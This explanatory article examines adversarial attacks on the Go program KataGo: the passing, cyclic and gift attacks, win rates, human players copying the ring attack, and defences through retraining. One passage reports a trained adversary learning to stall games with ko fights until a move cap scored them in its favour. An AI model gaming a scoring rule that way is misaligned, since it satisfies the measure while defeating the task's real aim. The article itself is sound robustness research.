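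In January 2023 the headline win rate became "over 77 per cent", but it came from a different attack, the new cyclic-adversary. This adversary won 77.6 per cent of 500 games against Latest when Latest had 2,048 visits and no defence against early passing. When Latest had the defence, the adversary won between 72 and 79.6 per cent of games, depending on how much the adversary searched.

This adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The team then extended the training to victims with many thousands of visits, and the headline win rate rose to "over 97 per cent". That figure is against Latest with 4,096 visits, twice as many as in the earlier result, and again without the defence. The team also changed "professional-level" to "superhuman" in the paper's title.

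The headline win rates of 50, 77 and 97 per cent come from two different attacks rather than from improvements to one. The 50 per cent figure belongs to the passing attack, which never worked reliably against a superhuman victim. The other two belong to an attack that did, so the strength of the later victim is not evidence that the passing attack works against superhuman programs.

### The win rates in the final version

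In the table, "network only" means the adversary predicts KataGo's moves from its network's output alone. "Full search" means the adversary also simulates KataGo's search.

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | How the adversary predicts KataGo | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 (no search) | network only | 99.9% |
| Passing | 8 | full search | 87.8% |
| Passing | 8 | network only | 15.3% |
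| Passing | 16 | full search | 8% |
| Cyclic | 1 (no search), with defence | network only | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096, with defence | network only | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 4,096, without defence | network only | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | 1,000,000 | network only | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10,000,000 | network only | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 84 per cent for 36 wins, and from about 69 to 91 per cent for 41 wins. These intervals overlap too much to show whether KataGo defends any better with ten million visits than with one million. The games do show that it defends better than with 4,096 visits, and that the adversary still wins more often than it loses.

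An appendix to the paper gives 76.7 per cent for what appears to be the same setting as the 72 per cent figure. That is well within the interval, but the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into the exact number.

KataGo's strength also depends on how many search threads examine positions in parallel. To finish these games in reasonable time, the team used 10 threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. The search normally uses the result of each visit to choose where to look next. With many threads, it has to start new visits before earlier ones have finished, which tends to make it weaker for the same number of visits. A single thread might have done somewhat better, but it would have taken far longer.

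### The earlier attack on AlphaZero

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues attacked a reproduction of AlphaZero. Their attack won 90 per cent of games when the program played without search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits. This appears much better than the result of the passing attack, which failed at 32 visits.

But 800 visits mean different things for different networks, and nobody had tested this AlphaZero against people or against KataGo. The program is proprietary, so Wang and colleagues could not run it themselves. They tried to place it on the human rating scale by several routes and got very different answers:

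- Through GnuGo, a much older and weaker program, it comes out at 3,174, among the top 300 players in the world.
- Through the program Pachi with 100,000 simulated games per move, it comes out at 3,419, at about the level of a top-100 player.
- Through Pachi with 10,000, it comes out at 3,813, just below the best human.
- Through earlier versions of AlphaGo, it comes out slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat by four games to one in 2016.

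The first and third routes differ by 639 points, a gap at which the stronger side wins 39 games out of 40. Both start from programs far weaker than AlphaZero, so small errors in those programs' human ranks may grow large by the end of the chain. The last route treats a match with two hours for each player as if it measured AlphaGo's strength at one second per move. KataGo's rating has a firmer basis, because its chain begins with a program that had played top professionals.

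The team also revised its account of this rival result. In the first version, it said only that the victim was at least as strong as a good amateur, and argued that it must be much weaker than the original AlphaZero. After Timbers and colleagues explained that they had used the original code and the full length of training, the team put the victim's strength somewhere between a top-300 player and slightly superhuman.

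This weakens the 2022 abstracts' claim to describe the first successful attack on a Go program at the level of a top professional. Timbers and colleagues may have succeeded earlier, against a victim using 800 visits, but outsiders can't check how strong that victim was. Anyone can check the strength of the cyclic attack's victim by downloading KataGo and running it with 4,096 visits.

### Wins against a weakened victim

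Critics of the passing attack objected that KataGo's network is not meant to play without search, and the strength estimates support them. With 8 visits, KataGo reaches the top 500, and the attack needs a compute-heavy simulation to keep winning. With 32 visits, KataGo's strength would be around 3,540 on the straight line in the first table. That is still below the best humans, but the attack is already useless, so we can learn nothing from it about superhuman play.

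The same objection fails against the cyclic attack, which wins 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The attack still wins 82 per cent at one million visits, which matters because a limit of 4,096 could itself be a handicap. The team reports that ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. At the same speed, 4,096 visits take roughly a second or two, and one million take more than six minutes. A human professional has much longer than a second or two to think about a difficult move, and a fair match might give KataGo the same time as the human.

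### What more search corrects

With unlimited search, a program could examine every continuation and would never make a mistake. Enough search would therefore defeat any attack, so the useful question is whether that much search is feasible.

The adversary's win rate may fall at higher visits for reasons other than KataGo evaluating the danger better. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's play also becomes harder for the adversary to predict, because the adversary models a victim without search. Its play also becomes less like the play the adversary trained against. And KataGo might form fewer rings when it searches more, for reasons unrelated to detecting the threat.

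To test the effect of search more directly, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The team then had KataGo search these positions with more visits. The adversary does not play in this test, and the ring is already on the board in each position. In the table, an inconclusive move is one that puts off the decision.

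| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Search helps in these positions, but KataGo needs around 50,000 visits to solve half of them. The sample is small and contains only positions in which KataGo had failed at 1,600 visits, so the results in the first row were bound to be poor.

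These games came from an older adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. Against the final version, KataGo has to look further ahead to see the threat. The team sampled 25 wins by the older adversary and 25 by the final one, the latter against KataGo with ten million visits. For each win, the expert counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the older adversary and 8.4 for the final one, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The two extra moves matter because the number of continuations multiplies with every move that a search has to look ahead.

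The most extreme test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. Given a billion visits at its last chance to win, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. This shows that no practical amount of search can be relied on to find the winning move once the game has reached such a position. KataGo would not necessarily lose every game with a billion visits, since it might avoid these positions earlier on.

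The demand that KataGo have "enough" search needs a limit. Without one, a critic could raise the budget after every defeat and never be proved wrong, because a large enough search would play perfectly. At ten million visits per move, KataGo would take more than six days to make 150 moves on a good home computer. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth of that budget when it beat the professionals.

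Ten million visits is a reasonable budget for some purposes, though. The team describes a billion visits as about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, which implies budgets of around ten million on tournament hardware. The 72 per cent is therefore best read as a result at the upper end of what serious competitors use. It comes from 50 games, and several hundred would be better.

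### The adversary's own budget

Limiting only the victim's search can make a contest unfair to the victim. The passing attack won 87.8 per cent of games when KataGo had 8 visits per move and the adversary had 200. The adversary used about half of its visits to simulate KataGo's replies, each with its own search, so it made roughly 900 network evaluations per move, against KataGo's 8. The attack would have failed if KataGo had searched as much as its opponent.

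The cyclic attack easily passes this test. The adversary normally uses 600 visits, which is about a seventh of the victim's search when the victim uses 4,096 visits and less than one ten-thousandth when it uses ten million.

The adversary would probably win more often if it searched more. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and the expert found that it had reached a winning position in five of those nine. In those five games it set up the ring correctly but then made a mistake, because it modeled KataGo as replying without search. The team returned to the five positions and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search. It found the right move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000.

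Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, only 6 per cent of what KataGo was using. If the adversary had won those three games, its win rate would have been 88 per cent instead of 82. The published figure therefore underestimates how well the adversary could do with the same computing budget as its victim.

Amounts of training are harder to compare. The final cyclic adversary used 14 per cent as much computing in training as KataGo but took only about 4.6 per cent as many steps. Computing is the fairer measure because it includes running KataGo's search. The early versions often gave the adversary's training in steps, which understates how much computing the attack needed.

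Most of that training was unnecessary for the main result. After using 4.7 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training, the adversary already won 64.6 per cent of games against the defended Latest network playing with 4,096 visits. At 7.6 per cent it won 94 per cent of games, and the remaining training raised this only to 95.7 per cent.

The adversary spent all this time preparing for a single opponent, which could not prepare for it, though human players also study their opponents before a match. This difference in preparation would be a serious objection if the team had claimed that the adversary was the better Go player. When the aim is to show a weakness in one program, the preparation is part of the method, provided that the team reports how much of it there was.

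### What a report of a win should specify

A win rate against KataGo can be checked and compared only if the report gives:

- the exact network, and any changes to the program, such as a ban on early passes
- the victim's visits per move, with the number of threads and the time this takes on stated hardware
- an estimate of the victim's strength at that setting, and the opponents it rests on
- the adversary's visits, including any search it carries out on the victim's behalf
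- the computing used to train the adversary, and what access it had to the victim's network
- the number of games, the rules and the komi

By this standard, "over 80 per cent against near-superhuman KataGo" is almost uninformative. A usable version of the strongest claim would be that an adversary with 600 visits per move won 36 of 50 games against the KataGo network Latest, which had ten million visits on 1,024 threads. It would also specify that the games used modified Tromp-Taylor rules with a komi of 6½, and that the adversary had trained against copies of Latest and its predecessors for about 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor.

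## People who use the cyclic attack against Go programs

Kellin Pelrine studied the cyclic adversary's game records and then beat strong Go programs with the same attack, without a computer's help during the games. The adversary had played about a million training games and consults a copy of KataGo's network before every move, whereas Pelrine had only the records and his own reading of the board. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary had found a strategy people can learn, not just a sequence of moves that confuses one network.

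### Pelrine's games

*Human games*, a page on the project's website, gives these results:

| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | ranked 9 dan on KGS | 14 wins in 15 games |
| JBXKata005 | with nine handicap stones | won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 games |

JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo with no connection to the research team, was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine played it under the server's normal conditions for human players. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

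Fifteen games are too few to measure the win rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to nearly 100 per cent. But an amateur playing normally would almost never win. On the team's rating scale, even a weak professional should beat KataGo with 512 visits only about once in 25,000 games.

For the game at 100,000 visits, KataGo used a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as Latest. The page shows only one win against each program at this setting, which is too few to estimate how often the attack works. The wins do show that a person can carry out the attack even when the program searches far more than it needs to beat the best players.

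Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary he learned the attack from, which had won only 8 of 132 games. The comparison is not exact, because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits in those games. Pelrine probably did better because he could respond to the moves Leela Zero actually played, while the adversary kept preparing for the moves KataGo would have made.

The handicap game is the most striking. The weaker player in a handicap game takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, usually nine at most. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

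By a rough calculation, Pelrine had to capture more than 60 points of area, about a sixth of the board, to overcome the nine stones he gave the bot. Komi of about seven points compensates White for Black moving first, and by a common rule of thumb each further stone is worth about twice that, so nine stones give Black a lead of about 120 points. Capturing a ring changes the margin by twice the area that the ring and its inside cover, so he needed to capture an area of just over half that lead. He needed still more if the bot outplayed him elsewhere.

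### How a person carries it out

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* gives a recipe for human players:

1. Build a small group in the program's territory, with barely enough eye space to live, or begin with stones there that already look dead.
2. Let the program surround this group, and meanwhile put a loose wall around the surrounding stones so that they can't break out.
3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if you seem certain to lose the capturing race.
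4. Answer the program's threats when you have to, but otherwise keep filling liberties while it plays small moves elsewhere.
5. Once you are clearly ahead in the race, complete the capture, or first contest some more territory.

Go players learn to count a race before starting it, and the third step goes against this. In an invented example, KataGo plays Black, and its ring has twelve liberties, all on the outside. White's group inside has a single two-by-two eye and no other liberties. Players count such an eye as five moves, because White can capture the first stones that Black puts into it. With five moves against twelve, White is hopelessly behind.

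But whenever KataGo plays elsewhere, White fills one of the ring's liberties without losing any of her own. After seven such moves, the ring has five liberties left, and KataGo can still win the race by one move if it starts at once. After eight, the ring has four, and White wins even though KataGo moves next. The original count was correct, but it made White's position look hopeless because it assumed that KataGo would fight for the ring.

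Carrying out the attack still takes skill. White does not get a free move when KataGo makes a threat she has to answer, so she has to judge which threats she can ignore. She also has to build the wall without leaving a gap and notice when the lead in the race has changed. The post's author warns that most readers could not do it. He compares Pelrine, an amateur 6 dan, to an international master in chess, who is unusually skilled but not a professional.

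The cyclic attack requires more skill at Go than the passing attack but less exact imitation of the adversary. The passing attack has a simpler plan, but it depends on details of stone placement that are hard for a person to copy.

### Other players and other programs

According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt (a strong Chinese program) and Sai (an open-source program based on Leela Zero). The list does not include win rates, so it is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but not that people can exploit every program as reliably as Pelrine beat JBXKata005.

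In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the paper's authors pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which FineArt and Golaxy, another Chinese program, misjudged ring positions. The author cautioned that a program might misjudge a prepared position but never let an opponent reach it from an empty board. Later wins showed that opponents can reach such positions against FineArt, but the video alone does not show this for Golaxy. The person who posted the video also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones, which would make Pelrine's handicap win less unusual.

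FineArt's developers, unlike KataGo's, have not published their program for anyone to download and attack. Pelrine learned from games against KataGo and could use the same plan against other programs without seeing their networks' outputs or playing many practice games. Wang and colleagues infer that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it against a closed one.

Players had found weaknesses in Go programs before the cyclic attack. Some searched for a game that a bot had lost and replayed its key moves. Others used the flying dagger opening or ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Developers had largely countered the opening and ladder methods. The paper's author said that, to the team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first that consistently beat top programs running substantial search and did not rely on repeating a fixed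 sequence of moves.

The team knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before, although amateurs and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019. A learning program found the attack, and people could use it soon afterwards.

### Amateurs against the adversaries

The adversarial programs that beat KataGo are easy to beat. Tony Wang, a novice Go player and one of the paper's lead authors, won both his games against the cyclic-adversary. *Human games* also records his results against the pass-adversary, which he beat by 253.5 points as Black and by 314.5 as White. The board has 361 points, so he held most of it at the end of each game. The pass-adversary's strategy did not work against an opponent who kept playing until the dead stones were off the board.

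The cyclic-adversary's public games on KGS followed the same pattern. It beat other bots with the ring attack while losing to human novices.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating fits the adversary's results. Its win rate of 97.3 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 visits would put it about 620 points above KataGo and far above every human, but it ranked around 17 kyu on KGS.

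The comparison between KataGo and professionals has the least direct support, because the team estimated Latest's strength through other programs rather than by matching it against people. But few players would dispute that KataGo is stronger. 羅 (*擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. In an interview with the Korean newspaper 서울신문 (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026), Shin said that beating AI without a handicap would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

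Pelrine's wins fit the loop if it is a relation between strategies instead of players, though they seem to contradict Shin. Pelrine loses to KataGo like other amateurs when he plays ordinary Go, but he wins when he takes the adversary's role and plays to capture the ring. He did not have to become stronger than a professional to do this. The attack would be a poor choice against a professional, who would see the danger and save the ring.

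### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* originally described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, and that nobody had solved Go in this sense. The author had meant "solved" in the conversational sense of a game at which computers are better than any human. He changed the title but kept the argument that the best programs are not superhuman if strong human players can beat them.

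One reader wondered whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since he played it at 100,000 visits and the adversary had played it at ten million. Others answered that the team considered KataGo superhuman at about 128 visits or more. One of them called it strongly superhuman at 100,000 visits, "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

The dispute is about that exception. "Superhuman" can mean that a program beats the best players when they play as they normally do or, more strictly, that it beats every strategy a person can carry out. KataGo meets the first standard, but the versions that Pelrine beat fail the second. They failed it even before anyone knew about the cyclic attack, because the weakness was already in their networks.

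The recipe for the cyclic attack is public and takes a few sentences to explain, so the fact that only a few people know it is a weak reason to call a program "superhuman" without qualification. If a 6-dan amateur can win 14 games out of 15 with the attack, professionals who learned it should do at least as well. The program could then go from beating nearly all professionals to losing to nearly all of them, without any change in how it plays.

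A better defence is that the strict standard may be too demanding, because every human champion has weaknesses too. The post's author thought a computer trained against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would find flaws in his play and win consistently, but he expected that a person would have to be a top grandmaster to exploit them. KataGo's flaw is different because a player far below the top can exploit it. A human champion who lost a large ring of stones would also be on guard in the next game, while a program with a fixed network can lose the same way every time.

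The post's title is also broader than the evidence supports, since nobody had tested every strong program. "Superhuman in ordinary play" would accurately describe the versions Pelrine beat and make clear which opponents the claim excludes.

### Whether the win belongs to the person

One commenter on the post thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because they had carried out a strategy that another program found. That program had trained with 7 to 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

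The post's author compared this to preparing for a chess match. If he studied Carlsen's games with a computer, found a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings and won with it, he would have beaten Carlsen. The same would be true if a friend had found the winning line, or if he had read it in a book that Carlsen hadn't read. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score is the same wherever that knowledge came from.

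The commenter replied that the amount of help matters, and that at some level of computer assistance the person is no longer the one winning. Someone who could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, and train a program against it, would have an advantage that normal preparation can't give.

The author agreed that receiving moves from a computer during a game is cheating. But a player who prepares beforehand needs something short enough to remember, and nobody can memorise a winning reply to every possible move. He therefore remembers a general idea, which he has to recognise and apply on a new board. If a human trainer taught such an idea, people would call it a tactic or a strategy.

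He accepted one limit. If the computer discovered that two particular opening moves would make Carlsen have a stroke and play at random, winning that way would not really be beating Carlsen. His objection would be that the winner had to do so little, regardless of whether a computer or a person had discovered the moves.

On this test, Pelrine's wins are his own, because he had to build a different ring in each game, keep it closed and judge the race. Professional practice supports this conclusion. Nobody credits Shin's titles to software, although he told 서울신문 that he uses AI to analyse his opponents and find his own weaknesses, and that he prepares for opponents who analyse him in the same way.

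The commenter's worry is more convincing when applied to the discovery of the weakness than to the games. The adversary found it after people had missed it for years, so Pelrine's wins aren't evidence that humans understand Go better than KataGo. Preparing for KataGo also differs from preparing for Carlsen. As another commenter noted, Carlsen might have an answer ready for the refutation, or he could stop playing the opening. KataGo could do neither unless its network changed.

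### Ke Jie on winning by playing foolishly

Ke Jie, who lost the disputed LG Cup final in 2025, also lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017 (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). He remains a very strong player, and recently beat four world champions in a row to win a tournament for title-holders (羊城晚报, *野生”柯洁夺冠后求战*, 2026).

In August 2026 Ke Jie told viewers of a livestream that people could now more or less beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool, because someone had found the programs' weakness. His remarks are reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article that the user account Sanyan Caijing uploaded to a Chinese news site. According to the site, it only hosts such material, so his exact wording is somewhat uncertain.

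According to the article, Ke called this a less refined way to win, which relies on a bug instead of real strength. He said researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. They play in a confused style, and the program follows along and slowly loses. He added that the method works even when the player gives the program nine stones.

Ke does not seem to have named the cyclic attack, but the weak program, the human imitators and the nine stones all match it. His description of the play is only partly right, since KataGo easily beats people who simply play badly. The program may rate the attacker's moves as bad, but they have to form a closed ring and win a capturing race.

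His claim about the best current programs is also too broad, because KataGo's developers have since trained the program on ring positions. Whether a person can still beat a particular version depends on how well that training worked.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. This is plausible, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all learned by methods modelled on AlphaGo's successors, and all three misjudge rings. But "certainly" is too strong, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo and nobody outside the company can test it. Although Ke distinguished between a bug and real strength, he still counted such a game as a win.

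## Attacks on retrained and redesigned programs

In December 2022, David Wu added hand-written ring positions, based on the cyclic attack, to KataGo's training. KataGo's self-play games usually start from an empty board, but about 14 per cent start from positions that people have selected, such as those from the flying dagger opening. Wu initially started 0.08 per cent of the games from the ring positions. KataGo plays both sides, so the network learns from games in which a large ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues report that the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent, as online players found other ring positions to add.

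Retraining KataGo worked against the adversary that had prompted it, although the adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to collapse. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023. The updated adversary won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences: KataGo's method of adding positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. Each defence stopped or weakened the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

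### What a successful defence would have to do

Any Go program loses to a strong enough opponent, so preventing every loss isn't a reasonable standard for a defence. Tseng and colleagues propose three others.

The first test compares the program with people. A hypothetical observer who knows where the program will go wrong can let a competent human play some of its moves. The program fails if that person would reliably and deliberately get a much better result without the benefit of hindsight. The word "deliberately" excludes beginners who save a group by accident because they make unnecessary captures everywhere.

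The second standard is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins, say, half its games against the victim while searching no more than the victim does. This can never exceed the computing used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half the games. Researchers can only find upper limits, since somebody may discover an attack that needs less.

The third is how quickly extra search corrects the program's mistakes. One can compare this with how quickly extra search helps the program against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If it needs much more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat its own copy, something is wrong with its evaluation.

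All the defended programs failed to meet the first standard. In most of the new attacks, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the adversary's group inside it, which has few liberties and cannot escape.

### Larger rings and newer networks

The strongest KataGo network at the end of 2023 had trained about 3.3 times as much on ring positions as the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary from Wang and colleagues' last attack against a series of recent KataGo networks for another 1,098 days on a V100 graphics processor. The adversary then won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

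The researchers told Wu about the attack, and in February 2024 he added positions from it to KataGo's training. By May the attack's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. But the researchers then trained the older adversary for 293 days against the May 2024 network, and the new attack won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

| KataGo network | Extra training for the adversary (V100 days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
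|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Latest), before ring training | none | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The win rates in the table depend on the adversary as well as the victim, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat after May 2023. The last adversary also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. It had found a better attack that also worked against the older network. The team suspects that the previous adversary had settled early on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

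The extra 293 days are less than 1 per cent of the estimated 41,511 days used to train the May 2024 network. Including its earlier training, the adversary had used about 9 per cent as much computing as its victim. The attack therefore took little extra computing for anyone who already had an adversary to start from. The team stopped training while the win rate was still rising.

The new attacks differ from the original in the shape of the ring and of the group inside. The adversary for the December 2023 network almost always builds the same inner shape, possibly because the added positions left it fewer ways to win. The adversary for the May 2024 network builds a larger, oblong ring. In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, KataGo completed the ring at move 198. That move made the loss unavoidable, but the adversary did not capture the ring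 until move 233, so a search at move 198 would have had to look far ahead to find the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier programs by hand, learned these attacks too. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the fixed inner shape against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded when his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off a row of stones attached to it. KataGo let him capture those stones and was still well ahead, but it then missed its last chance to save the ring.

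The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine beat the same network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. A year of training on ring positions had therefore made KataGo harder for him to beat, but not impossible.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not use rings. They started from an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it for another 1,697 days. The resulting adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. It gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, which brings a dead group back to life.

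Go players call the underlying pattern "sending two, returning one". In the invented position below, the adversary plays Black (X) and KataGo plays White (O). The top and left sides of the diagram are edges of the board, and White's outer stones are safe and continue beyond the diagram. It is White's turn.

```
. O . O O
X X O O .
. X O . .
. X O . .
X X O . .
O O O . .
```

Black's six stones have one eye, the two-point space on the left edge. They need a second eye in the corner and cannot make one if White answers correctly. If Black plays in the corner, for example, White connects the stone on the top edge to the stones on its right. White can safely leave the position alone, but suppose White plays in the corner instead. Only the top row changes over the next three moves:

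| Move | Top row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting position | `. O . O O` |
| White plays in the corner | `O O . O O` |
| Black plays the third point and captures two stones | `. . X O O` |
| White plays the second point and captures one stone | `. O . O O` |

White's last move would recreate the starting position. KataGo plays these games under positional superko, which forbids this, so White has to play elsewhere. Black then fills the second point, which makes the corner a real eye, so the group has two eyes and is alive. Under area scoring, the 11 points in and around the group go to Black instead of White, a change of 22 points.

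Under the basic ko rule, White could recapture, because that rule only forbids returning to the position before the opponent's last move, when White had two stones in the row. Black would then be dead again. White would still have gained nothing from the gift, because the board would be the same as if White had passed. Under territory scoring, White would also be a point worse off, having lost two stones and captured one.

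Another version, situational superko, forbids repeating a position only when the same player is to move. White could recapture under this rule too, because it was White's turn in the starting position and it would be Black's turn after the recapture.

Even under positional superko, White can recapture, but only after making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. The two extra stones change the board, so recapturing no longer recreates an old position. The attacker therefore has to leave as few threats on the board as possible.

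In a sampled game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept doing so in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, so capturing two more stones there would save its group. KataGo offered them at move 344. The adversary captured them, superko prevented KataGo from recapturing, and the adversary completed its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be winning, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

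Nobody has explained why KataGo offers the stones. It trained under superko, and its network receives an input that marks moves superko currently forbids. But when KataGo offers the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the input does not yet mark it. KataGo also trains under other ko rules. Under the basic ko rule with area scoring, the offer wastes a turn but loses no points, and late in a game a turn may be worth very little. The network may have learned that the offer is harmless there and carried this over to superko. One could test this guess by changing the ko rule in the network's input and comparing how likely it is to offer the stones.

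### A blunder or a technical win

The result of the gift attack, like that of the passing attack, can depend on the ruleset. If KataGo had been allowed to recapture in the sampled game, it would probably have kept its lead.

The gift otherwise has little in common with the passing attack, in which the adversary won because the referee counted dead stones as alive. After the gift, the adversary's group is alive, and two people scoring the finished game would count it as alive too. The gift is an ordinary blunder, because it gained KataGo nothing under any of the three ko rules and KataGo could have avoided the loss by playing almost anywhere else, although the blunder does far more damage under superko.

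While training this adversary, Tseng and colleagues ran into a real problem with the rules. They had capped games at 900 moves on a full-sized board and scored the board as it stood when a game reached the limit. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they hit the limit. The team worried that it might stall in positions that it would win if scored early but lose if play continued.

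The team changed the reward so that a game that reached the limit counted as a loss for the adversary. This cut the share of such games from 59 to 22 per cent. The share fell to zero only when the team made reaching the limit worse than the heaviest normal defeat. As with the passing attack, training had rewarded the adversary for how the game was scored when it stopped. But this time the team changed the reward during training, before stalling could produce disputed wins.

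### Why search stops the gift attack

The gift attack's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. The adversary used 600 visits to KataGo's 512, but the extra search doesn't explain its success. When Tseng and colleagues limited this adversary and two later ones to 64 visits, the three adversaries still won between 55 and 91 per cent of games against victims with 512.

A better explanation is the number of moves between KataGo's mistake and its consequence. In a gift game, the dead group comes to life only a few moves after the mistake, and the attacker cannot lengthen this sequence. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come dozens of moves before the capture, so KataGo has to search much further ahead to find the capture.

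Pelrine could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo did not search. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones, even when he set up the right shapes. He thinks the attacker has to balance the whole board. KataGo plays elsewhere if valuable moves remain there, and otherwise it searches the area around the gift, which reveals what will happen. The adversary can apparently strike this balance at 512 visits, but a person would find it very difficult.

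The adversary was also highly specialised, winning no games against Latest or the transformer program even when they had only 4 visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions the adversary creates, so the weakness seems more common than its results suggest. After he added such positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

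### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added positions only in response to known attacks. A more systematic defence would keep looking for new attacks and training against them until none were left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting with Latest and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, they first trained the victim on 82 per cent self-play games and 18 per cent games against a frozen copy of the current adversary. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it. The self-play games kept the victim from forgetting how to play ordinary Go. Afterwards the victim was only about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest at 4,096 visits, and still far stronger than any person.

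In every round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against its current adversary when the victim had 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though these adversaries play badly in every other respect.

The adversaries also kept finding new kinds of ring. One put a very large group inside the ring, later ones used small groups with kos, and the last tended to use a small diamond-shaped group. The team's Go expert thought that a person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against them all, but the victim program had to learn each variation separately.

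The adversary trained last in each round, so the victim never trained against its ninth and final version. That version won 59 per cent of games against the victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It also won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

This was a demanding test, because the adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim. Someone attacking a finished program would normally see only the final version. The team therefore trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate ones:

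- One started from the early, non-ring version of the cyclic adversary. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- The other started from the finished cyclic adversary. It won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

Both adversaries still attack rings. The first adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and gets the victim to build a ring with gaps, which the victim can normally close in time. When the adversary threatens one of the gaps, the victim closes it, leaving the ring with only one liberty. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones instead.

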